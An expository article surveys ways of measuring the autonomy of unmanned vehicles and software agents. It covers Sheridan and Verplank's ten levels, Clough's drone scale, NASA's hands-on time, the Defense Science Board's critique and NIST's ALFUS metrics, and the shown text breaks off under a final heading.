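# Measuring the autonomy of unmanned vehicles and software agents

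## What it means to measure a machine's autonomy

Measuring a machine's autonomy means stating, as a rank or a number, how far it can carry out a task without a person's help. One of the earliest attempts, in 1978, concerned remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Engineers have since measured the autonomy of military drones, robotaxis, the control software of a hydroelectric plant and, most recently, programs that run on large language models. Military planners have used such measures to write requirements for future machines, and buyers use them to choose between existing ones.

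Suppose a water company needs to inspect a flooded tunnel and is choosing among three underwater vehicles. The first only responds to a joystick. The second follows a route that an engineer programs beforehand and stops if something blocks the way. The third plans its own path around debris and turns back when its battery runs low. The company has only one inspector to spare and wants to know which vehicle she can leave alone in the tunnel while she does other work, but the sales brochures may well describe all three as autonomous.

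Much of the vocabulary for such comparisons comes from a working group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convened in 2003. Its glossary, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (edited by Huang, 2008), defines an *unmanned system* as a powered physical system that carries no human operator and acts in the physical world to accomplish assigned tasks. The definition includes stationary systems, such as a ground sensor left in a field, but excludes missiles and artillery. A *software agent* is a program that pursues goals by choosing its own actions, with or without a physical body. The *operator*, in the broad sense, is the person who directs, supervises or rescues the system while it works. Huang divides this job into narrower roles, including a supervisor who assigns missions, an operator who steers and a mechanic who deals with faults. The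 division matters to the water company because a vehicle that needs no help from the person steering it may still take up a mechanic's whole afternoon.

### Automation and autonomy

The inspector cannot walk away from the joystick vehicle. The other two are harder to tell apart because both complete the inspection without her in a clean tunnel, and they differ only when the tunnel changes. In engineering, *automation* usually means a fixed pattern of action that a machine executes whether or not the action has the desired effect. *Autonomy* is the ability to take account of changes in the surroundings and act on them. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, illustrates the difference with a toaster. An automatic toaster burns some bread because it heats every kind for the same time, whereas an autonomous one would sense how brown the bread was.

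A draft entry in Huang's glossary makes much the same distinction. It excludes machines that run a preloaded sequence without adapting from the recognised modes of unmanned operation, even if they carry sensors for safety. By that definition, the vehicle with the preset route is automated, and only the one that plans around debris has any autonomy to measure.

Huang defines autonomy as a system's ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act toward goals that an operator or another system assigns. An autonomous machine still follows orders rather than choosing its own purposes, but the orders leave more of the steps for it to decide.

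### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

The best-known ranking is a generation older than the NIST glossary. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a scale of ten levels from full human control to full computer control. According to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the popular view at the time was that a system was either automated or not, and the scale was a reply to that view. The scale has been worded in several ways, and the table paraphrases the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

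| Level | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person takes every decision and action, with no help from the computer |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
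| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

The scale does not measure the same quantity throughout. From level 2 to level 4, the computer does more of the finding and sifting of options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in consent, since the computer needs the person's approval to act at level 5 but acts at level 6 unless the person objects. From level 7 to level 9 only the reporting changes, so a vehicle at level 7 and one at level 9 could make exactly the same inspection.

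Small changes in a scale's wording can also change a machine's level. In the version on PetroWiki, an encyclopaedia for petroleum engineers, a machine at level 1 carries out the physical operation and a human does everything else, which describes the joystick vehicle well. In the version on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, the human at level 1 "must do it all", so the joystick vehicle fits less well. SKYbrary uses the scale to place decision aids for air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5, lower than the levels at which aircraft autopilots had operated for years.

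The scale, then, mostly ranks who decides. Critics say it doesn't tell designers which level to choose, though *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the original paper never intended it to. Others object to dividing autonomy into levels at all. A commentary in eVTOL News, which covers electric vertical-take-off aircraft, argues that a machine is either autonomous at a given task or not, depending on whether anyone supervises it. That seems right for one task at one moment, but a mission contains many tasks. A vehicle that steers through the tunnel unsupervised may still need the inspector to judge whether a crack is serious, so a buyer needs some way to grade its autonomy across the whole mission.

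Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy makes every gain in autonomy look like a loss of control. He treats the two as independent dimensions and wants designers to aim for a high level of both. A single rank therefore cannot show both how much the machine does and how much control the person keeps.

### The washing machine

None of the ten levels refers to how hard the task is. The NIST group's standard example is a washing machine, which runs a wash cycle without anyone's help and beeps at the end. Taken literally, the scale puts it at level 7, but as Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) point out in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, nobody considers it highly autonomous for that reason. They therefore scored the difficulty of the mission and of the environment alongside independence from the operator.

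One could answer that a washing machine is merely automatic and that no one should put it on the scale in the first place. A thermostat is harder to dismiss, because it senses the room and reacts. Goodrich and colleagues work that case through with some simple mathematics. Take every state in which a machine might start, and trace the sequence of states that follows within a time limit. All those sequences together are the machine's *behaviour potential*, BP. The sequences that pass through a goal state make up its *success potential*, SP. The ratio between them is *fulfilment*:

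fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

The bars stand for the size of each set. In the example, the room starts somewhere between −30 °C and 30 °C, and the thermostat turns on an air conditioner whenever the temperature is at or above the desired value. It has 20 minutes to cool the room to that value. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, every sequence succeeds and fulfilment equals 1, so the thermostat never needs help. But its behaviour potential is tiny, because it can only switch one appliance on or off.

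Fulfilment also depends heavily on the conditions of the test, so a figure for independence means little without the terrain, the settings and the deadline. Goodrich and colleagues simulate a robot that has to cross a grid of 17 by 17 cells to the opposite corner. In one run, each move has a 90% chance of going the intended way, and fulfilment is high. In another, the chance is only 40%, the robot has less time, and its software gives less weight to distant rewards. Fulfilment is low in that run because the best policy the robot can compute keeps it near the start, where it avoids the high risk of hitting a wall in the narrow passages ahead.

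*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) addresses the same difficulty by grading autonomy in two ways. The first is a five-level scale of user intervention, from a system that only supplies information to one that needs nothing beyond the request. The second is the variety of situations in which the system still performs well enough. A car that can complete a journey both on a clear motorway and in a crowded city centre is more autonomous than one that can manage only the motorway, even if no driver touches the wheel of either. Similarly, if a brochure reports a machine's spotless record in a clean concrete pipe, that is weak evidence for the water company of how the machine would perform in a pipe half full of fallen brick.

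### Ranks, ratios and combined scores

Huang defines a level as a "relative position or rank on a scale". A scale of ranks is *ordinal*: it fixes an order and nothing else, like finishing places in a race, where the winner may be a second ahead or a minute. On a *ratio* scale the steps are equal and zero means none, so that "twice as much" has a definite sense. The share of a mission during which a person intervenes is a measurement of this kind. If the inspector spends 6 minutes of an hour's dive at the controls of one vehicle and 12 minutes at the controls of another, the 12-minute vehicle took exactly twice as much of her time. (It does not follow that the 6-minute vehicle is twice as autonomous. The ratio holds for minutes.)

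Level 4, where the machine recommends one option, does not represent twice as much autonomy as level 2, where it lists them all. In the NIST volumes, Huang and colleagues write that the gaps between consecutive levels may or may not be constant, and they mention a proposal to space the levels logarithmically. In the glossary, Huang expects the larger gaps to be near the top, where the technology is not ready.

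When autonomy levels are averaged across tasks, the ranking of two vehicles can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose vehicle A works at level 3 when it navigates and level 8 when it photographs the walls, while vehicle B works at level 5 in both tasks. A's average is 5.5 and B's is 5, so A looks more autonomous. Now suppose an engineer thinks that the step from recommending an action to carrying one out is much bigger than the others, and adds 3 to every level from 5 upward. The levels stay in the same order, but A's scores become 3 and 11, with an average of 7, and B's become 8 and 8, with an average of 8. B now looks more autonomous, although neither vehicle has changed. Anyone who averages levels should therefore justify the size of the gaps between them.

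A buyer will usually want more than one measurement anyway. A *profile* keeps them apart, with one score for each quality, and engineers sometimes draw it as a radar graph, a chart with one spoke per measurement. A *composite score* merges the measurements into one number, often by a weighted sum, once someone has rescaled minutes, metres and ranks to a common range. The merging loses information, and Huang and colleagues show how much with three possible designs for a system. Their scores for the difficulty of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and independence from the operator are:

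| Design | Mission | Environment | Independence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Simple work, little help | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Demanding work, easy setting | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

No inspector would treat these as interchangeable. The NIST group generally regarded a single index as over-simplified, though it left open whether the sum might help designers weigh costs against benefits. The weights are also a problem. Molina writes that choosing the tasks and weights for composite indices that rank AI models is a design decision on which there is no consensus, and the same could be said of the water company's spreadsheet. Composites remain in use because a buyer has to choose one machine, and a profile settles that choice by itself only when one machine is at least as good as the rest on every spoke.

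### Capability, permission and use

An autonomy score can measure capability, permission or use. *Capability* is what a machine can do unaided. *Permission* is what its owner or the law lets it do unaided. *Use* is what it actually did unaided on a particular occasion. An example from Goodrich and colleagues shows how capability differs from permission. A clothes dryer with a moisture sensor can adjust its own heat, but a person can force it to keep the heat fixed. The dryer is then still capable of adjusting the heat, because its sensor works, but it no longer has permission to do so.

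Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe what a machine is permitted to do. Goodrich and colleagues read them as specifying who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting the machine's behaviour, on the assumption that the machine is capable of it. A careless company could therefore run a bad vehicle at level 10. The NIST framework mixes permission and capability, since its definition includes both the missions a system is capable of performing and the human independence "that can be allowed" while it performs them.

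How much of its autonomy a machine uses varies from minute to minute. An aircraft's autopilot, for example, holds the approach path until bad weather makes that impossible, then disengages and leaves the flying to the pilot. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish a nominal level of autonomy, which describes the system or the task in general, from the instantaneous level at some point in a mission. They list the relation between the two as an open issue.

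The distinction affects how the water company reads a dive log. Twelve minutes of intervention in an hour might mean that the vehicle got stuck, that company rules require the inspector to confirm every turn, or that she was nervous and took the joystick unnecessarily. A log with no intervention could come from an excellent vehicle or from an inspector who wasn't watching. To tell these cases apart, the company needs to record why she took over and, when she did not, whether anyone was watching.

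## Clough's numbered scale for military drones

Military planners must specify how autonomous a drone should be before it is built, so they can't rely on operating records such as dive logs. In 2002 Bruce Clough, who led work on control automation at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposed a numbered scale for drones in the paper *Metrics, Schmetrics!* The laboratory called the ranks Autonomous Control Levels. They describe what the aircraft can do by itself, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision.

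The Pentagon at the time wanted unmanned weapons that would keep its own people away from enemy fire, and researchers were trying to minimize the supervision these weapons needed. In *UAV Swarming*, Clough (2002) estimated that the control software of a new aircraft had grown over two decades from about 100,000 lines at $200 a line to 400,000 lines at $500. He projected that an autonomous drone of about 2007 could need 4.5 million lines at $600 each, for a total of $2.7 billion. Such costs give planners good reason to ask how much autonomy a mission needs.

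Clough separated autonomy from intelligence. He wrote that bacteria are stupid but quite autonomous, while his three-year-old daughter was very smart but mostly not autonomous. According to Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, he wanted to know how well a drone does its assigned tasks without moment-to-moment oversight from an operator. By that test, a drone with crude software can be highly autonomous if it does those tasks well.

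### Two earlier measures

Engineers already had at least two ways to score a robot's autonomy. Mark Tilden, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had devised MAP, which gives a robot a score of up to 5 for each of three abilities: mobility (moving), acquisition (gathering, storing and using energy) and protection (fleeing from threats or fighting them off). MAP suits a machine that has to survive on its own better than it suits a military drone, because a drone that a ground crew refuels would score poorly on acquisition however well it flew. Atyabi and colleagues add that MAP does not measure how drones interact with one another and distinguishes only weakly between levels of autonomy.

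The Draper Laboratory, a US engineering laboratory, came closer with its *three-dimensional intelligence space*. Two of its three axes are task planning and situational awareness (a system's grasp of what is going on around it), and the scores are plotted on a radar graph with three spokes. Unlike MAP, the method takes account of operational matters, and it can describe several drones under common control. However, its scale is coarse, and a team of drones reaches the outer edge of the graph, so a better team cannot score any higher.

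Atyabi and colleagues also object to two of the axes, task planning and situational awareness. They argue that task planning is not necessarily a sign of autonomy. The method scores situational awareness by how many sensors a system has and how it combines their data, so a drone with six cameras could outscore a drone with two even if its software could not interpret any of the images.

Atyabi and colleagues illustrate a deeper problem by imagining three versions of an underwater vehicle that has to visit a series of points in a strong current, with obstacles on the way. The first plans its own path and reschedules its tasks when it falls behind. The second plans its own path, but an operator rearranges the tasks. In the third, a person controls everything. The Draper measure gives all three the same triangle because it records which functions are present but not who supplies them. An operator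 with a perfect communications link can therefore make a remote-controlled vehicle look as capable as an autonomous one. Atyabi and colleagues also tried MAP and Clough's scale on the same vehicles and concluded that none of these measures truly brought out the differences and that all were open to interpretation.

### From remote control to groups of drones

Clough's scale is a ladder on which each level adds functions to the one below. The table follows Atyabi and colleagues' summary.

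| Level | What the drone can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing by itself: a person flies it by radio |
| 1 | Carry out a mission that someone planned beforehand |
| 2 | Switch between several ready-made plans as the situation changes |
| 3 to 5 | Deal with faults and unexpected events, as a single drone |
| 6 to 9 | Coordinate and cooperate with other drones, up to full autonomy |

Accounts of the scale differ on the number of levels. Atyabi and colleagues say there are nine levels but number them from 0 to 9, which makes ten, and other published versions of the chart go up to level 10. The chart describes each level in columns covering what the drone perceives, how it analyses its situation, what it decides and how it works with others.

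At levels 1 and 2, a person plans all of the drone's possible actions in advance, with one plan at level 1 and a handful at level 2. From level 3, the drone has to cope with problems such as a failed part. From level 6, the scale concerns groups of drones rather than single aircraft. In Atyabi and colleagues' version, four of the ten levels are open only to drones that work with other drones, and a drone that flies alone can't rise above level 5, even if it flies for a month without help.

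### When the columns disagree

A storm-tracking drone that NASA studied on paper shows how aircraft are placed on the scale. *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, by Young, Yetter and Guynn, describes several possible missions for unmanned aircraft that fly very high for days or weeks. In one, the aircraft would cruise more than 1,000 kilometres to a severe storm, climb above 60,000 feet and follow the storm for four to ten days.

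Placing the aircraft on Clough's scale means rating it on each column. For perception, it would use radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to follow the storm around it. For analysis, it would adapt its flight controls if a control surface, such as a rudder, failed. For decisions, it would replan its route in flight based on its instrument readings, rather than just choose among ready-made plans. Those three columns suggest a level between 3 and 5. The storm mission involves no other drones, so the aircraft gets no credit for cooperation and stays at level 5 or below.

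Suppose the engineers cannot get the adaptive controls to work, which is quite possible, since Young and colleagues list them among the mission's technical challenges. The aircraft might still perceive and decide at level 5 but handle faults only at level 2. Its overall level is then 2 if a level counts only when everything beneath it is in place, 5 if the best column counts, and 4 if the three columns are averaged. A manufacturer would presumably prefer 5, but a commander who has to fly the aircraft into a storm should care more about the 2, because the missing function is what would let it return with a jammed rudder.

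Swarms, the subject of Clough's other paper, are harder to place on the scale. He informally defined swarming as getting "a bunch of small cheap dumb things" to do the work of an expensive smart one. Each member senses only what is near it and reacts by simple rules. Fish, for instance, form a school when each one heads for the centre of the group, lines up with the others and avoids collisions. A member of a swarm has no plan, so on a strict reading it fails level 1 and belongs at level 0 with the radio-controlled model aircraft, even though nobody is steering it. A more generous reading would place it at level 6 or higher, above the storm tracker, because it acts as part of a group.

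Swarms survive faults because they have members to spare, not because they handle faults in the way the middle levels of the scale require. Clough contrasted them with *teams*, in which each member has a role, knows the others' roles and follows a plan, and in which losing one member can cripple the group. The order of the levels suits teams, since a team member needs plans and some way to cope with faults before it can be relied on, but it is wrong for swarms.

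The chart's user could report a separate level for each column. At a 2003 meeting of federal agencies, which Clough attended, participants discussed a hypothetical ground vehicle with level 5 for mobility, level 3 for reconnaissance and level 4 for communication. NIST's *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003) adds that a group of vehicles should get a level for what it does as a group, such as travelling in convoy, instead of inheriting its members' levels. That would solve the problem of the swarm. But reporting the columns separately gives a single drone a list of numbers, which many of the scale's users hoped to avoid.

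### Shorter scales

The NIST working group first met in 2003 and considered five sets of definitions, including the Air Force levels. The participants endorsed none of them. Some opposed numbers altogether, because numbers make autonomy seem to increase in equal steps, and preferred named modes of operation. Others replied that soldiers relate better to numbers. The group decided it wanted both a simple scale, from 0 or 1 up to 10, for commanders and managers, and a detailed specification that engineers would use to place a given machine on the simple scale.

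NASA's planners for high-altitude aircraft found the Air Force levels "too many and too nuanced" for scientific missions and replaced them with six levels. Each has a nominal *hands-on time*, the percentage of a pilot's attention that the aircraft needs to fly safely.

| NASA level | Name | Hands-on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote controlled | 100% |
| 1 | Simple automation | 80% |
| 2 | Remotely operated | 50% |
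| 3 | Highly automated or semi-autonomous | 20% |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Less than 5% |
| 5 | Collaborative operations | At most 100% of one operator's time for the whole group |

Hands-on time improves on Clough's levels in one respect, because someone can measure it with a stopwatch. It also bears directly on staffing. At level 3, where each aircraft takes 20% of a pilot's time, one pilot could in principle look after five aircraft, and at level 4 more than twenty. In practice the number would be lower, because two aircraft might need help at the same time. Young and colleagues warn that the figures vary with the mission.

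The NASA scale has the same irregularity at the top as Clough's. Aircraft in a level 5 group need to be only at level 3 individually, so a group can reach the top of the scale even if none of its members is fully autonomous. Level 5 is therefore a different kind of achievement from level 4, and aircraft can reach it without passing through level 4.

Hands-on time also leaves out everyone except the pilot, including the people who operate the cameras and other sensors. A later Pentagon study found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by drones. A drone could therefore be at level 3 or 4 based on its pilot's hands-on time and still need many other people to support it.

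Sholes (2007) presented another revision of the military scale in *Evolution of a UAV Autonomy Classification Taxonomy*, a paper given at an IEEE aerospace conference five years after Clough's.

### The advice to drop levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the study that counted the 170 people, also recommended that the US Department of Defense (DoD) stop using levels of autonomy. Its task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics had reviewed many of the DoD-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful" to the people who design autonomous systems.

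Part of their objection was that a drone has no single level of autonomy. A mission consists of many functions, several of which run simultaneously, and each can be divided differently between people and software. A drone might fly between waypoints by itself while one person examines its video and another decides where it should go next. It is then at several levels at once, and the mixture changes between take-off, patrol and landing.

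The board was more worried about how levels affect a development programme. Once a programme adopts a scale, engineers aim for the next level and add whatever functions it requires. They pay less attention to the displays and tools that let the operator tell what the drone is doing. When conditions change in a way that nobody planned for, the military has to fill the gaps with more people. The board attributed most roadmaps of this kind to popular versions of Sheridan's levels, which were meant only as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. But its complaint about milestones built on computer functions applies at least as well to Clough's scale, which is a list of functions.

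The board's charge that levels cause brittle designs has weaker support than its charge that a drone can be at several levels at once. The overlap between levels follows from how missions work, and the storm tracker shows it on a small scale. The charge about brittle designs rests on the judgment of experienced people after briefings and site visits. The board did not compare programmes that had used levels with programmes that had not. Its report also gives another explanation for the figure of 170 people. The military had expected to keep about 20 drone patrols in the air but came to demand 85, around the clock, which was more than the system was designed for.

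The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine every system from three perspectives instead of using levels. The first is the chain of command, which covers the decisions the software makes for the vehicle's controller, the team leader and the mission commander. The second is the mission timeline, from planning and take-off to return. The third is a set of five trade-offs, including those between optimal performance in expected conditions and resilience in unexpected ones, and between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer applies.

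This framework reveals opportunities that a single autonomy level would hide. The board found that most autonomy had been applied to steering the vehicle, while people still assigned dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, even though planning software is well suited to that job. It also found that the military was underusing proven functions such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a lost connection.

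The framework does not produce a score. If two companies bidding for the same contract both filled in all three views, the buyer would still have to decide which drone was more autonomous or, as the board would prefer, which combination of drone and crew did the mission better. The board called for a formal measure of brittleness but did not supply one.

The Pentagon adopted at least the board's language. In March 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry by the head of the department's working group on autonomy, repeated the board's recommendation of the three-sided framework.

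### Is autonomy one thing?

A year later, the board's report prompted a broader critique, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues. They argue that the word covers at least two qualities, which are close to capability and permission. *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and *self-directedness* is its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers had abilities that NASA didn't let them use, because a mistake would have been so serious that a large team of engineers managed them closely. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

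Clough's levels mostly grade self-sufficiency, so a level 5 drone may have functions that the rules of its mission forbid it to use. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the order of the levels is also not always clear, because a machine can be high in self-sufficiency and low in freedom, or the reverse. A member of a swarm, for example, has a great deal of freedom but very little self-sufficiency.

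Several of Bradshaw and colleagues' other objections concern how machines work with people. They object that levels treat different kinds of work, such as doing a task and working in a team, as equivalent. Clough's scale does this by ranking coordination with others above repairing one's own faults. The cooperation in its upper levels is among drones, so a drone could reach the top level and still be a poor partner for its operator if it never made clear what it was doing or when it would finish. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines that people can observe, predict and redirect, and no level of Clough's scale requires any of that.

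They also share the common complaint that levels give designers too little guidance, which matters less to a buyer comparing finished drones. Their essay shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the board's findings, because it quotes the board at length and one of its four authors, David Woods, had written some of the research the board relied on.

Newman (2020) goes further in the eVTOL News commentary *Coming to Terms*, calling levels of autonomy unsound as a concept. He argues that a task is either done autonomously or supervised. Applied to Clough's scale, his argument would turn each level into a checklist of tasks, such as whether the drone can fly its route or handle an engine fault unsupervised. This would be clearer than a "level 4" and would remove much of the disagreement over columns.

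But the two sets of critics disagree. The Defense Science Board describes autonomy as a continuum, and says that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree, just as there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines". If that is right, every military drone would count as supervised under a strict choice between autonomous and supervised.

### The case for a shared shorthand

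People who want common definitions of autonomy point first to contracts. The agencies that met in 2003 needed to tell companies what to build and then check whether they had built it. The Army was about to write requirements for Future Combat Systems, a large programme of new vehicles, and had asked for autonomy levels in time for the next draft. A requirement for "an autonomous drone" would have been nearly useless because any bidder could claim to meet it.

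A decade after the board's advice, Penney and Olsen (2022), a former fighter pilot and a serving Air Force officer, proposed a new framework in a paper for the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace research group. As Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, Penney pointed out that the Pentagon's existing categories sorted unmanned aircraft by size, weight and flying altitude, none of which measures how much an aircraft can do by itself. She argued that it is not enough to know autonomy when one sees it. She said the Air Force's requirements staff accepted the need for defined terms and were working on a framework that was less far along.

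Penney's argument shows that buyers need shared terms, but not that those terms should be numbered levels. Named functions could work as well in a contract and would be easier to test. If a contract requires that a drone "returns to base without help after losing its radio link", a company knows what to build and an inspector knows what to check. If it requires "Level 3", they know this only if they use the same chart and agree on what to do when its columns point to different levels.

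## The NIST framework of mission, environment and human independence

In July 2003, people from more than 20 US government organisations met at NIST to agree on a chart that every agency and contractor could share. The project became known as Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. It was meant to cover aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines, from a single vehicle to a joint mission.

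Huang, Messina and Albus reported after the meeting, in *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, that one reason the agencies wanted more autonomy was that radio links could not carry all the data people would need to steer every vehicle remotely. Deep tunnels have no link at all. Operators who stayed close to their vehicles put themselves in danger, and some vehicles needed several trained operators, who then had little attention left for their own part of the mission.

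The participants proposed definitions of autonomy as different as "having free will" and a system's own ability to achieve its goals. They agreed more readily that a level of autonomy had to reflect the difficulty of the work, since otherwise a washing machine would rank high. An early diagram had axes for mission difficulty, environmental difficulty and the inverse of the operator's workload. It showed each system as a triangle with one corner on each axis.

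The group first called a system's position on all three axes its level of autonomy. By the time of *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), the group had renamed this *contextual autonomous capability*. "Level of autonomy" now meant only the position on the human-independence axis, with mission and environment as its context. The new name is a reminder not to compare levels without that context, because an ant and a robot vehicle might both be fully independent of people.

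The group also renamed two of the axes. It changed "human–robot interaction" to "human independence" so that all three scores would rise together, and "environmental difficulty" to "environmental complexity" because members thought "difficulty" was too subjective.

### Human independence

The most concrete measurement in the framework is the share of a mission during which the operator interacts with the system:

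intervention share = human intervention time / mission time

If the water company's inspector is at the controls for 12 minutes of a 60-minute dive, the share is 20%. Huang and colleagues relate such shares to levels in a reference table that also summarises the other two axes. In paraphrase, its main entries are:

| Reference level | Mission | Environment | Operator's part | Interaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
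| 10 | Several teams working together, all planning in real time | Fewest correct choices, most change and risk | Almost none | Approaching zero |
| 7 | A team of vehicles, much planning in real time | Few correct choices, fast-changing and hostile | Sets strategic goals and receives reports | 6–35% |
| 4 | One vehicle, some planning in real time | Some correct choices, changing but simple | Sets tactical goals and approves decisions | 36–65% |
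| 1 | Single skills or subsystems | Many correct choices, static and simple | Decides and supplies waypoints | 66–95% |
| 0 | The simplest two-way tasks | Static and simple | Remote control | |

Each programme then defines its own levels from these summaries. The bands are wide, so a vehicle that improves from 35% to 6% stays in the same band, although one that improves from 36% to 35% moves up. The midpoints are almost the same as the hands-on times of 80%, 50% and 20% that NASA's planners chose for high-altitude aircraft. This match is weak evidence that the boundaries are right, because both sets look like round numbers that someone picked rather than results from trials.

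Intervention time is easy to record once someone has decided what counts as intervention. Huang and colleagues suggested dividing it into time spent operating the vehicle, monitoring it and acquiring sensor data, but left the details for later. Suppose the inspector steers for 12 minutes of an hour and watches the screen for another 30. Intervention takes up 20% of the hour if only steering counts, which fits level 7, but 70% if watching counts too, which fits level 1.

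The length of the mission also affects the result. If a vehicle goes through the tunnel at half speed, taking two hours, and still needs 12 minutes of help, its share is 10%. It looks more independent than the faster vehicle, although the inspector did just as much work and waited twice as long.

The share also doesn't distinguish one 12-minute rescue from 24 half-minute interruptions, though the interruptions would stop the inspector from getting much else done. Huang's slides about the project, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, list other metrics that would help, including how often people intervene, how skilled they must be and how many operators each vehicle needs. Participants at the first workshop had also suggested counting person-hours per flight hour, which could include the large crews that a pilot's hands-on time leaves out.

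The framework's second ratio is called human planning time over mission time, but Huang and colleagues describe it as the portion of the mission plan that a person generated in advance. If an engineer takes 6 minutes to write the whole route for an hour's dive, the ratio of times is 10%, but the portion of the plan she wrote is 100%. If she spends two days on the route, the ratio of times is far above 100%. The portion of the plan is more useful because it shows how much of the planning the vehicle does, but it is harder to measure because there is no obvious way to decide what counts as half of a plan.

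Another metric is the level at which the operator gives orders. At the top, she assigns a mission and leaves the rest to the system. Below that she sets strategic goals, then tactical goals, individual tasks, a route or the autopilot, and at the bottom she controls individual motors. This metric can give a different result from the percentage of time she spends interacting with the system. An operator who enters new waypoints for 6 minutes of every hour interacts for 10% of the time, which fits level 7, but the table puts an operator who supplies waypoints at level 1.

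Workload is the least settled of these metrics. Huang and colleagues rate it low, medium or high but do not define the boundaries between these levels. They wonder whether to measure it by the number of screens an operator handles, her mouse clicks or the share of time she can look away. They also warn that different evaluators may notice different things, and that an operator's training and physical condition affect the result.

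Two more metrics concern how the system and the operator share decisions. One ranks how well the system communicates. At the lowest level, people decide what it should report, and at the highest, it finds the right person and negotiates with them. The group also considered adding Sheridan's levels, the best-known scale of autonomy, as a single metric on one of the framework's three axes.

Some participants at the first workshop doubted that the human's and the robot's shares should add up to 100%. A commander who sets goals for a dozen vehicles may be busy all day and still leave them nearly all the decisions. A high intervention share would then reflect the demands of the commander's role more than any weakness in the vehicles.

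### Mission complexity

The mission metrics fall into four groups: tasks, collaboration, planning and situational awareness. The task metrics rely on *task decomposition*, which means splitting a mission into smaller and smaller tasks and counting the layers and the tasks. A military mission could have layers for the division, brigade, battalion, company, platoon and single vehicle, followed by layers for the vehicle's skills, elementary movements and actuators. A simpler version has three layers, for groups, vehicles and skills.

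Missions with many layers tend to be hard, but a single vehicle can also have a hard mission, such as getting through busy traffic or identifying one person in a large city. The framework therefore includes metrics for the knowledge a task requires, the task's uncertainty, the number of decisions, and how those decisions affect one another.

The number of tasks also depends on who lists them. One engineer might describe a tunnel inspection as 6 tasks and another as 60. Huang and colleagues accept that the breakdown may vary with the vehicle's equipment and the design method, and they recommend a standard NIST method with fixed layers. In driving, staying in a lane would belong to a middle layer and setting the steering angle to a lower one. Two companies' bids would be easier to compare if both used this method, but each company would still have to judge how finely to divide the work within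 a layer.

The lowest grade for collaboration means none, and the next means cooperation among a vehicle's own subsystems. Higher grades involve outside partners, and the highest requires some understanding of the mission's purpose. A vehicle that works alone can do better under this framework than on Clough's scale, because collaboration is only one part of its mission score. The upper levels of Clough's scale are open only to drones that work with others.

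Some of the collaboration metrics count communication channels, types of data and how often the partners exchange information. These are easy to count, but two vehicles may score highly because neither can manage its part alone and they must exchange messages constantly.

### Environmental complexity

For the environment, Huang and colleagues propose a general measure that they call the *solution ratio*:

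environmental complexity = possible choices / correct choices

A choice is correct if it serves the mission. A robot in the middle of a wide, flat field can go in any direction without trouble, so every choice is correct and the ratio is 1. If it could head in eight directions and only two avoided debris, the ratio would be 8/2 = 4. Complexity is infinite when no choice is correct. The ratio for a robot that cannot move is 0/0, which is undefined.

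The reference table inverts the ratio, dividing correct choices by possible ones, so the hardest environments have the lowest values. The direction matters when combining several areas into one score. Suppose a mission crosses ten areas, and every choice is correct in nine of them but none is in the tenth. The average is infinite when possible choices are divided by correct ones, but the table's ratio gives 0.9, which makes the mission look easy even though the robot cannot finish it.

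The ratio also does not measure how hard it is to carry out a correct choice. It can be 1 both on a railway and in a tunnel through rubble. The authors therefore add grades of difficulty that depend on clearance. A bridge narrower than the vehicle is beyond its capability, one about 5% wider is "highly restrictive", and open ground is unrestrictive.

These grades bring back the problem that the change of name was meant to solve. A large robot can cross a ditch that stops a small one, but it cannot fit on a narrow bridge that the small one can cross. The score therefore depends on both the vehicle and the place, so a buyer cannot grade a tunnel once and use that grade for every bidder's vehicle.

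The group had earlier tried to list the features of environments in detail, under nine headings such as weather, mobility and the electromagnetic environment. This produced some measurable items, such as the number of obstacles in a square kilometre, but no formulas for their combined effect. Clay, for instance, may be easy ground until heavy rain makes it nearly impassable for a light vehicle, so soil type and weather are not much use separately.

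### From subtasks to a score

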